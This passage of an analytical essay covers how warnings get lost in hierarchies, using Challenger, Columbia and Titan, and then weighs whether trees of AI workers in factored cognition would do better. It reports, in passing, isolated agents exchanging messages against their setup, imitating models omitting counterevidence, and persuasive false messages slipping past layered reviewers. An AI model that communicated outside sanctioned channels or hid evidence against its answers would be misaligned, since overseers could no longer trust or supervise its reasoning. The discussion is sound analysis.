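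Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening his team ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. When Thiokol came back on the line, it called the data inconclusive and recommended launching, even though inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait under the usual rule.

Mulloy phoned Aldrich about half an hour later to say that storms at sea might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings. He told the Commission that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so he considered this a Level III matter that had been settled at his level. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known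 all the facts.

### The evidence nobody put together

The engineers' warning was weaker than their evidence. During the teleconference, someone objected that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The people on the line compared only flights with damage, and these were spread over the whole range of temperatures. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

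| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to these joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. A bounded-context worker with the full list could have worked this out in minutes, but somebody had to think of including the undamaged flights, and neither NASA nor Thiokol did. So although the data existed, Moore would have received a judgement that the engineers couldn't support with numbers, even if everything they said had reached him.

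### How damage became normal

The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings at all. The Commission followed what happened to that standard:

- In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody reported this at the next top-level review.
- In 1984 Thiokol calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test, so NASA accepted some erosion.
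- In 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the second ring held. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. Levels I and II apparently didn't know about the constraint.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each time engineers and managers examined an unexpected result and found a reason to accept it, they came to expect such results. She argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules and believed their own reasoning, so the disaster could happen without anyone knowingly taking an unacceptable risk.

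A reviewer who compares each flight only with previous ones may never notice such a drift. If each flight may exceed the worst earlier damage by 10%, the limit is 2.6 times as high after ten steps, although no reviewer has approved an increase of more than 10%. This is a serious problem for bounded-context workers, who would probably receive the latest limit without its history. They could catch the drift if they also received the original standard, which here was zero damage.

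The other explanation is pressure and concealment. In December 1985, Brian Russell of Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system while it was still unsolved. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them upwards.

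Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for the years before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers also accepted some erosion. Pressure explains more of the evening before the launch, when the engineers objected and their managers overruled them. But the two worked together, because Marshall's managers could find the objection unreasonable only after years of accepting damage.

Pressure can also affect how an organization classifies an event, and therefore who hears about it. In 2024 the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule had such serious problems that its two astronauts came home on another spacecraft. NASA did not class the flight as a serious mishap until February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts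 Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

### Columbia and the last line of a slide

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch on 16 January, and the shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, again killing all seven people on board. Nothing was supposed to hit the shuttle under the design requirements, but foam had come off on most earlier flights, and managers had started treating it as a maintenance problem.

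Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident investigation board counted three separate requests for images, all unsuccessful. The head of the mission's management team had asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for images, and nobody she asked knew of one. As with Challenger, the worried engineers therefore had to prove the danger, and they had to do it before they could get the pictures that could have shown it.

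They also prepared slides about the possible damage. The title of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. Near the bottom, a line in small type gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in those tests, so the foam was 640 times as large as anything tested. Edward Tufte, who studies how people present information, analysed this slide for the board. Senior managers heard only a short spoken summary, with no hint that the tests might not apply.

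Nothing on the slide was false, and its last line gave the crucial number, but readers who didn't already know why the number mattered had no reason to pause on it.

### Multiplying the losses

If 90% of a message's substance survives each of five levels, 59% arrives (0.9⁵). If every part is equally likely to get lost, any particular detail also has a 59% chance of arriving. A second, independent route of the same length raises that chance to 83% (1 − 0.41²), because the detail fails to arrive only if both routes lose it.

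The economist Oliver Williamson used the same multiplication in 1967 to explain what limits the size of firms. He assumed that each level carries out only part of what the level above intends, and called the cumulative result control loss. If each level carries out 90%, then 59% of the effort five levels down serves the aims of the person at the top. The firm then needs about 1.7 times as much labour to do the same useful work as it would without control loss.

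Such models show why a small loss at each level matters, but they are too crude for cases like Challenger. Nearly all of the loss that night happened at two steps, when Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation and when Marshall's managers decided not to mention the dispute. The models also treat losses as accidents, but managers choose what to leave out.

Independent routes are hard to find as well. Aldrich told the Commission about several ways in which he might have learned of the problem:

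- Marshall discussed the O-rings with headquarters in the summer of 1985, but without his office.
- Marshall ordered new motor casings to test other joint designs, but the money didn't come out of his budget.
- The programme had a system for reporting anomalies, but Marshall no longer classed erosion as an anomaly.

Most of the routes depended on how Marshall judged the problem. Suppose one manager on the first route passes on a warning only 20% of the time, while the other four levels still pass it on 90% of the time. The warning then has a 13% chance of arriving. Adding a second route raises this to only 18% if that route also needs the manager's approval, but to 64% if it avoids the manager.

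More routes for warnings also let through more false alarms, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, where one approval is enough. When Columbia flew, the shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for about three-quarters of them. An official who received a warning about each component would have had trouble recognising the warning that mattered.

Distortion can build up the same way loss does. Feynman, the physicist from Los Alamos, was a member of the Commission, and his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about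 1 in 68.

If five levels each made the risk look four times smaller, that would account for the whole difference (4⁵ is 1,024) without any one manager exaggerating wildly. But Feynman did not trace the figures through the hierarchy, and the engineers didn't all agree. For the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or may have sincerely believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

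### When the warning arrives

Better communication doesn't help if the person at the top won't listen. In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people, including Stockton Rush, head of the sub's operator, OceanGate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of the official investigation. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush had ignored repeated warnings about the danger.

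A second route went through the US workplace safety agency, where OceanGate's former director of marine operations complained in 2018 that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to CBS News, OceanGate responded by suing him, and the investigators found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage others from speaking up. *Coast Guard investigation reveals OceanGate Titan tragedy was entirely preventable* lists an ineffective whistleblower process among the contributing factors. In the simple model, the director's warning counts as a success because it reached the person who decided.

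### If everyone were honest

The causes in these cases fall into three groups, and honesty would affect them differently.

The first cause is fear of giving bad news. Around 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had people take a telephone message asking another participant to call home about either good or bad news. When the news was bad, people were less likely to pass on the full message, and often told the other participant to call home without saying that the news was bad. They hadn't caused the news and faced no punishment for delivering it, so people can be reluctant even without OceanGate's methods. They also didn't have to lie to withhold it, so honesty would remove this cause only if it included volunteering information nobody asked for.

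Summarizing can also keep a warning from the people who decide. In February 1985, after damage on a cold flight, Thiokol and Marshall produced an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The Commission found that the version for headquarters was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. An honest manager who believed the damage was acceptable anyway might reasonably have made the same cut. By contrast, the managers in Radner's model add up figures, so they can condense thousands of them without judging which will matter.

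The third is that people don't know why a detail matters. On the morning of the launch, an ice inspection crew measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F (−13°C) near the lower end of the right one, where the joint later failed. The crew wasn't afraid or hiding anything, but it didn't report the readings because its job was to look for ice and no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

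*Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* similarly distinguishes interests that bias an organization's beliefs from the difficulty of merging its departments' differing views. Workers without interests of their own would avoid the first problem but not the second. Normalized deviance would also remain, at least in Vaughan's account, because it requires only that people sincerely accept the previous decision.

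Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme where standards hadn't slipped. A separate group tested the flight software the way a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, even though no flight had been in danger. The testers didn't have to persuade a chain of managers that an error mattered.

The facts Aldrich needed would have fitted into one sentence: Thiokol recommends launching, but its engineers opposed any launch below 53°F. A decomposition tree could require every answer to include the strongest objection raised against it, which would also help against persuasive errors. But a person with 100 helpers would receive up to 100 objections and could pass only one up, and choosing the right one takes some of the context the tree was meant to do without.

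## Changing the split when it no longer fits

Thiokol's engineers knew which joint worried them, but in some other organizations nobody knows there is a problem to report, because it comes from how two parts affect each other and neither part's team is looking there. This can happen when a firm keeps an old division of labour after its product has changed. Henderson and Clark (1990) used this idea in *Architectural Innovation* to explain why leading firms sometimes lose their market to a rival whose product looks almost the same.

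### Knowing the parts and knowing the links

Henderson and Clark distinguish component knowledge, which is about the parts of a product, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts work together. A fan maker with component knowledge can build good motors and blades. Architectural knowledge tells the firm which blade suits which motor. An innovation can make either kind of knowledge out of date, or both:

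| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas behind the parts stay the same | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| Ideas behind the parts change | Modular: a digital telephone dial instead of an analogue one | Radical: central air conditioning |

A maker of ceiling fans that has to compete with air conditioning can see at once that it knows too little about compressors and refrigerants. If it starts making portable fans instead, it may not notice that it has anything to learn, because a portable fan also has a motor, a blade and controls. But the portable fan's small motor limits the size of the blade, and the blade's performance now depends on the weight of the housing.

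### Five generations of one machine

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, which help to make computer chips. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and so transfers the pattern to the wafer. The basic ideas behind the parts stayed the same from the 1960s to the 1980s, but the way the parts worked together changed four times. This table shows who sold the most machines of each generation up to 1986, by value:

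| Generation | What the machine does | Leader's share | Previous leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Presses the mask against the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Holds the mask slightly above the wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Projects the pattern with mirrors, scanning across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | Projects it through a lens, one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
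| Second stepper | Uses larger lenses and aligns each area separately | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

No leader kept its position, although nearly all invested heavily in the next generation. If each leader had had an even chance of staying ahead, the chance of all four failing would have been only 1 in 16. However, Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it had several such changes, so the table can't show how often established firms fail at them in general.

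### "Merely a copy"

In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners. That year it introduced the first one that could also work in proximity mode, which protects the mask and wafer from damage. Customers rarely used the new mode, and proximity aligners became widely used only with Canon's machine later in the decade.

The difference lay in the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, the mechanism only separates the two while the operator lines them up, and its precision hardly matters because they touch during the exposure. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer, and how well it does this depends as much on the surrounding parts as on its own design.

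Suppose the gap must be accurate to within 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and each of four parts may be off by 2 microns. Every part can pass its own test while the gap is off by 8 microns. In a contact aligner, the same four errors would do no harm.

Kasper had only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the company mostly blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with its contact aligners. A team at Kasper also examined Canon's machine and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own. The team used criteria it had developed for contact aligners, which gave no weight to the gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

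GCA likewise called Nikon's stepper a copy at first. It later took the threat seriously but still couldn't match the machine. Nikon had changed how the optics fit with the other components, and GCA's engineers worked in a separate group for each component, so few people there were responsible for understanding the change. A firm that recognizes the problem may still lack the people to solve it.

Henderson and Clark acknowledge other causes. Kasper, for example, struggled with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times. The evidence also comes largely from interviews in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew who had won. This probably made the missed signals look clearer than they were at the time. But the rejected complaints and the two "copies" are specific events that fit the explanation well.

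### How a good design settles who talks to whom

Henderson and Clark's explanation can be put as a series of steps, using the fan:

1. While a product is new, firms try many arrangements of its parts. Once one arrangement wins, engineers stop reconsidering it and work on improving the parts.
2. The firm sets up a team for each part. (This is Conway's law in reverse, since the design now shapes the organization.)
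3. The teams talk about the links that matter. The motor and blade designers report to the same supervisor and meet every week.
4. They learn what to ignore. The people who design the controls need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of.
5. They learn where to look first. If a fan is too loud, they look at how the motor and the housing interact.
6. Someone changes the product in a way that makes a different link important. No meeting covers that link, and nobody's job includes asking about it.

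Each of these habits saves time as long as the design is stable, and a firm without them would probably improve its fans more slowly. But people can follow such habits without knowing what they depend on. In the 1970s a carmaker's engineers used their normal methods to design an engine hood from a new, thinner steel. In tests the hood vibrated with the engine, and the engineers realized that nobody quite knew why the methods had worked with ordinary steel. The makers of Fogbank similarly relied on an impurity they hadn't noticed.

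When the split no longer fits, better work within each team doesn't solve the problem, because the split limits which solutions people can find. *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000) also argues this.

### Firms that know more than they make

Some established firms avoid getting stuck with an outdated split. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt used aircraft engine controls to explain why firms that combine many technologies need to know about more than the parts they make themselves. When some technologies advance faster than others, or parts affect each other in unexpected ways, this extra knowledge lets the firm coordinate its suppliers and, if necessary, redraw the boundaries between their tasks.

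In *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, Prencipe (2004) describes how the three largest engine makers, which he calls A, B and C, moved from hydromechanical to digital controls. A and B initially owned control suppliers, but C had always bought its controls from independent firms. C was slower to see what digital electronics could do and had trouble fitting them into its engines. It then built its own expertise, partly through long-term research partnerships with universities, and caught up without buying a supplier. C also took out patents on how individual control components work, although it didn't manufacture them.

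C learned by watching and by writing the core software that governs the engine, while suppliers made the hardware. Engine makers also vary how much they do themselves. In one programme they may only specify what they need, and in the next they may do most of the development so that they don't lose the ability to do it.

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, rejects the 2001 explanation of why the ties between engine makers and their suppliers loosened. He argues that digital technology entered engine controls gradually, and that engines and controls always took turns advancing. This dispute is mainly about timing and causes, and firms could need surplus knowledge under either account.

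### A gearbox nobody could integrate

The same three firms also show how such knowledge disappears. The external gearbox of an aircraft engine had used the same technology for about twenty years, and engineers understood its interface with the engine well, so engine makers left its design and manufacture to specialists.

In the 1990s the engine makers built much larger engines for the Boeing 777, and the old interface began to cause trouble. Bearings in one gearbox seized because of poor lubrication, and two airlines had to ground their aircraft. Company C, which had bought its gearbox under an ordinary contract, had problems, and its technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company A, whose engineers worked in the same place as the supplier's, also had problems. Company B, which had an internal supplier, did well.

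The sample is small, and B differed from the others both in what it knew and in owning its supplier. Still, Company A's trouble suggests that sitting next to the specialists isn't enough if nobody on the engine side knows what to ask them. C built up knowledge about controls, which were visibly changing, but lost its knowledge of gearboxes, which had hardly changed for decades. People have little reason to keep studying a part that rarely changes, and the gearbox supplier had no reason to warn C that the interface would no longer suit the engine.

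### How much the integrator has to know

Keeping spare knowledge about everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. In *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001), Brusoni and Prencipe suggest that the need for spare knowledge depends on how fast the technologies behind the parts change and whether people can predict how the parts will interact. If the technologies are stable and the interactions predictable, buyers can simply combine parts from different suppliers. If the technologies change fast and the interactions are unpredictable, it is usually best for one firm to do nearly everything. In the mixed cases, outside specialists can do much of the work if the firm that integrates the parts also understands the ones it doesn't make. Cars are an example, because noise and vibration depend on the body, chassis, engine and drive-train together.

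*The Limits to Specialization* (Brusoni, 2005) argues that the way people solve problems limits how far they can divide the work of engineering chemical plants, even though these plants look ideal for the first arrangement. Engineers assemble them from standard units such as reactors and distillation columns, and chemical firms have handed most of the detailed engineering to contractors, reducing their own share from 29% in the early 1970s to 7% in the early 1990s.

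The limit arises because engineers have to go back and forth between synthesis and analysis. In synthesis, they choose how to break the design into subproblems, and in analysis they work out whether those subproblems have solutions. They can judge a split only by exploring the subproblems it creates, which makes it hard to give synthesis to one firm and analysis to another. For example, if a design requires separating two liquids, someone has to do the detailed calculation for the separation before they can know whether the design is sensible.

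An earlier version of the study, *Authority in the Age of Modularity* (2003), uses data from over 3,000 projects between 1985 and 1997. Joint teams had the best overall results, projects that contractors ran alone from the start had the worst, and projects that the chemical firms kept entirely to themselves fell in between. Some firms had outsourced so much that they could no longer specify what they needed or step in when something went wrong. The comparison takes account of project size and novelty, but firms with good engineers may also have been more likely to form joint teams, so working jointly may not fully explain the better results.

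The integrators kept their expertise in critical steps such as reactions and separation, but they didn't need to know everything. One engineer told Brusoni that for an ordinary module, knowing its operating range was enough. This is encouraging for factored cognition, but somebody still has to know which steps are critical.

### Signs of a bad split

These cases suggest some signs that a division of labour no longer fits, which people can watch for without already knowing a better one.

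Some faults can't be assigned to any team, because each team can show that its own part meets the specification. The teams then pass the complaint to one another, or someone blames the customer, as at Kasper. A manager could record how often this happens and which parts the complaints are about.

Repeated exceptions to the interface are another sign that the split no longer fits. Suppose the people who design a fan's controls start asking what the motor is made of. A cluster of such questions, unlike a single one, means the interface leaves out something they need. A fan with five main parts has ten pairs of parts. If ten requests for extra information fell on these pairs at random, the chance of some pair getting five or more would be only about 1.6%. Some pairs always produce more questions than others, so it is better to compare each pair's count with its own past counts. A person can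 do the counting for either comparison without knowing anything about fans.

Good parts that make a poor whole are also a warning sign, like the four parts that each pass their test but together ruin the gap. If a team greatly improves its part and the product gets no better, the problem may be in a link between parts, though another part may also be holding the product back. And if a firm thinks a rival has copied its machine, but the copy works better, the firm should ask why.

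Most of these signs appear only after something has gone wrong. A split can also hide a better option without causing any fault, as it did with the bus detour. In the 1950s, RCA had all the technology for a portable transistor radio but saw little reason to pursue one. It left the opportunity to Sony, which used technology licensed from RCA.

### Who in a tree could see them?

In a decomposition tree, the first person who could notice a fault between two parts is the lowest person above both. Ought's thought experiment has two layers of helpers, with 10,000 workers at the bottom, and each worker shares a direct superior with only 99 of the others. For about 99% of pairs, the only person above both workers is the one at the top, who has just seconds for each answer. A sensible split puts strongly linked parts close together, but an unexpected link can join any two parts.

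The person at the top also sees only the current question, so an exception looks harmless even when it is the fifth of its kind. The tree would therefore need a record kept across questions and a worker to count the entries. That worker could report that two parts keep causing trouble together, but someone who understands both parts, at least roughly, would have to decide how to regroup them.

A tree does have one advantage over GCA, in that nobody has to move to another department when the split changes. It could also answer the same question with two different splits and compare the results. If one tree divides line B into buses and tolls and another gives the whole line to one worker, the first will answer 1,100,000 and the second may answer 1,000,000. The difference is a reason to look for what the first tree missed. But if the worker with the whole line doesn't think to look at a map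 either, both trees will answer 1,100,000.

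## What carries over to trees of AI workers

Trees of AI workers differ from human organizations in more ways than how easily they can change how a task is split, so judging one by the other is risky. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the comparison is fair anyway, and several other researchers disagreed.

### A deliberately one-sided case

Wentworth called his post a rant and said his considered views were kinder. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly companies divide thinking, even though most people in them mean well. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve writes it with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract alone, even though people have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive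 to make such pairs work.

One reader replied that companies clearly achieve things no individual could, and that the most valuable start-ups usually have many employees. Wentworth answered that companies tend to hire after they succeed, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours as one person, so their output alone doesn't show that each could have worked on a small, simple piece.

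He accepts production lines and competitive markets as good divisions of labour, and is more optimistic about dividing mathematics than anything that involves the real world. He objects to plans that need every subproblem to divide well. If 99% of subproblems divide well and a project contains 300 of them, there is only about a 5% chance that all 300 do (0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation is too pessimistic if researchers can find a way around a subproblem that doesn't divide well, or give it to someone with more time.

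### Shared goals and free labour

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that human organizations are full of people with different interests. As he reads economics, theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources all depend on this. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the waste in these theories would disappear. The members of HCH do share their goals, and their labour is free, so he asked why that wouldn't be enough. (Dai was rather sceptical of HCH himself but thought Wentworth was too confident.)

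His summary leaves out team theory. In an example from that theory, two road crews share a goal but still waste a crane because neither knows how urgent the other's job is. Free labour would help only if that information could reach the right crew in time.

Wentworth's own answer was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. Economists mostly study it as a question of rewards, but he thinks the information about who contributed what matters at least as much. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and didn't try to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

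Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating who could do what. Then they set a price of one dollar, payable to the house, for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Someone whose dinner with friends carried a risk of 20 in a million paid 20 dollars, and nobody had to discuss it. The housemates trusted each other to report honestly, so the price saved time mainly because people could see from it how much their risks mattered to the rest. This wasn't purely a case of shared goals, though, since each housemate wanted their own dinners.

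Free labour would make some kinds of credit assignment easier. Suppose a tree gives a wrong answer. If one of 100 subanswers is at fault, workers can recheck them all. If the problem is that two correct subanswers don't fit together, workers would have to compare 4,950 pairs, which few firms would pay for but a tree could do quickly. With 10,000 workers at the bottom, there are about 50 million pairs. If one comparison in a thousand raises a false alarm, someone has to deal with 50,000 false alarms, and free labour doesn't give the person at the top more time.

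Another of Wentworth's critics suggested that HCH could devote more than 99% of its work to checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. On this view, the problems of bureaucracies would make HCH inefficient but not incapable. Wentworth replied that some judgements can't be delegated. If you can't tell an expert from a convincing fake, you probably can't tell who else could, so asking more people doesn't solve the problem. You also can't tell whether the tree has overlooked an important question unless you already know the question. This seems right for the bus detour, at least until a tree that splits the task differently returns a lower price.

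### Four differences from a bureaucracy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave four reasons to expect more from AI workers than from a human bureaucracy:

- **Aims.** Typical employees don't care much about the organization's official goal, whereas an AI worker might only try to do its task.
- **Protocols.** People have to work out a good way of cooperating only once, and then every copy of the model can use it. A human organization has to train each employee.
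- **Size.** If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰.
- **Outside rules.** Governments and the public impose rules on large organizations that small teams can often ignore. An AI tree presumably wouldn't face such rules.

Wentworth doubted that AI workers' aims would differ from human workers' aims, because most proposals of this kind train a model to imitate people. The imitations would also have human habits, such as leaving out evidence against their own answers. Shah had in mind a model that has learned to do the task but doesn't have an office worker's other wants. He thought that producing such a model was the hard part, and that even copies with human wants would have less office politics because they are identical. Developers can't yet assume that AI workers will stick to their assigned arrangement.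 In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

Wentworth accepted that protocols are easier to teach to copies of a model than to employees. If teaching a method takes ten hours per person, a firm with 10,000 employees needs 100,000 hours, while the copies need only the same written instructions. But he thought that if so much depends on protocols, they should be central to the proposals, and researchers should already be testing them on people.

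On size, he replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can claim a trend will reverse at a scale nobody has tried. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. A tree with 2¹⁰⁰ workers is also 100 levels deep, so a crucial detail would probably get lost on the way up even if each level dropped it only 1% of the time.

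Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* suggests a more specific limit on the benefits of size. Companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would probably have played only slightly better than its best player. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. The article also points out that a company can't think faster than its members, because their speeds don't add together. AI workers could run much faster than people, but a single worker that fast might be able to do the work without a tree.

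One reader suggested that AI developers would also impose burdensome rules of their own, such as requiring workers to keep their reasoning transparent. Shah expected developers to choose their feedback much more carefully than the public does when it regulates a bureaucracy, but wasn't sure about the transparency requirement. That uncertainty matters because people want to use factored cognition mainly so that they can supervise the reasoning.

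Shah and Wentworth disagreed mainly about very large trees, and neither had good evidence about those. Each expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone. Shah thought his copies would need time to practise a protocol and adapt it, and Wentworth thought his would refuse to form a bureaucracy.

### Persuasive errors on their way up

Wentworth's most original argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that the most persuasive messages in a huge tree reach the top whether or not they are true. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and return an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The next worker passes the argument on if it is persuasive, and a huge tree produces many such messages.

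Consider 1,000 workers, each with a 1% chance of sending a false alarm. Every reader above them receives ten messages and passes on the one that looks most urgent, so three layers of readers reduce the 1,000 messages to one. If false alarms always look more urgent than ordinary answers, the chance that a reader passes one on is:

| Which false alarms readers notice | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
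| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Each reader independently catches 90% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All readers miss the same 10% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Readers who each get ten messages must catch 90% of the false alarms just to keep the rate from rising. With 100 helpers, as in Ought's thought experiment, they would have to catch 99%, with nine seconds for each message. Copies of one model are probably closer to the last row than to the middle row, since an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

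Experiments would help, because a persuasive claim loses much of its appeal when it fails a test. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run experiments. However, supporters of factored cognition mainly want to use it for questions where test results would come too late.

### Abstractions that leak

An engineer who joined the discussion thought factored cognition would fail because abstractions leak, meaning that a simplified description of a part always leaves out something that other parts turn out to depend on. In his experience, ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. He thought the project would fail with 100 people who each spent a tenth as long on it.

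In his last job he had worked on algorithms, laser specifications, chip specifications and users' requirements, though he wasn't the best at any of them. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, or a chip problem disappeared when he realized that users needed something slightly different. Like the members of ATLAS, he could find such solutions because he knew about several parts.

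This objection applies to AI workers too, because it concerns the problem itself. A better protocol could pass more information between the parts, if someone knows what to include. A model that can quickly read every specification could also take over the engineer's role. That would probably work better than using many workers who each work briefly, but the project would then depend on one worker with a lot of context, which factored cognition was meant to avoid.

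### What copies lack

Human workers also have advantages that Shah's list leaves out, such as learning on the job. Sailors who plot a ship's position have usually taken bearings themselves, and a new employee who misunderstands a colleague's figures will know better next month. An AI worker that starts fresh on each subtask knows only what its training and instructions contain. Iterated amplification retrains the model between rounds, but this doesn't help a worker that has just discovered something odd about the current problem. To pass the discovery on, the worker has to write it down and somebody has to read it.

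AI models are trained on far more text than any employee has read, but that training covers little of what an organization never wrote down, such as which supplier's figures are usually late. Someone who copies a firm's official procedures into a tree of AI workers may therefore leave out part of what made those procedures work.

Copies also make the same mistakes, so a third copy of a model may add as little as a third human computer working from the same badly written page. One early test of the obvious remedy, using different models, was disappointing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

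### Teams of models with equal budgets

The main experiment of Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. All had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so agents in a team had less to spend individually. Two of the team types resemble parts of a decomposition tree. In one, a coordinator divides the task and combines the results. In the other, the agents work separately and a program simply joins their answers. The average success rates were approximately:

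| Task | Single agent | Coordinator with workers | Separate workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in Minecraft, however, takes three steps in a row: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft. A coordinator given this task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task itself.

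Averaged over all tasks and team types, the difference in performance between teams and a single agent was close to zero. Coordinated teams needed nearly four times as many turns as single agents, and the most elaborate type of team needed six times as many.

The paper also says that separate workers amplify errors 17.2-fold and coordinated teams only 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' activity, and don't measure wrong results. Separate workers failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

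Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their own averages include exceptions. Teams whose members debate as equals did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Coordinated teams did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where its success rate was only 34%. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for there being only six kinds of task.

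This is good evidence that the type of task matters more than whether a team does it. It is weaker evidence against factored cognition, because the equal budgets rule out Dai's free labour and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### For and against hierarchy

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how to organize AI teams. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) arranged agents like a company, with executives who plan, workers who draft and review, and a final layer that checks the answer. They compared this with a flat team in which nearly all the same agents discussed the task as equals. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and always used 46 to 79% fewer tokens. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models. With one of those two, it got 69% right and the hierarchy got 59.5%.

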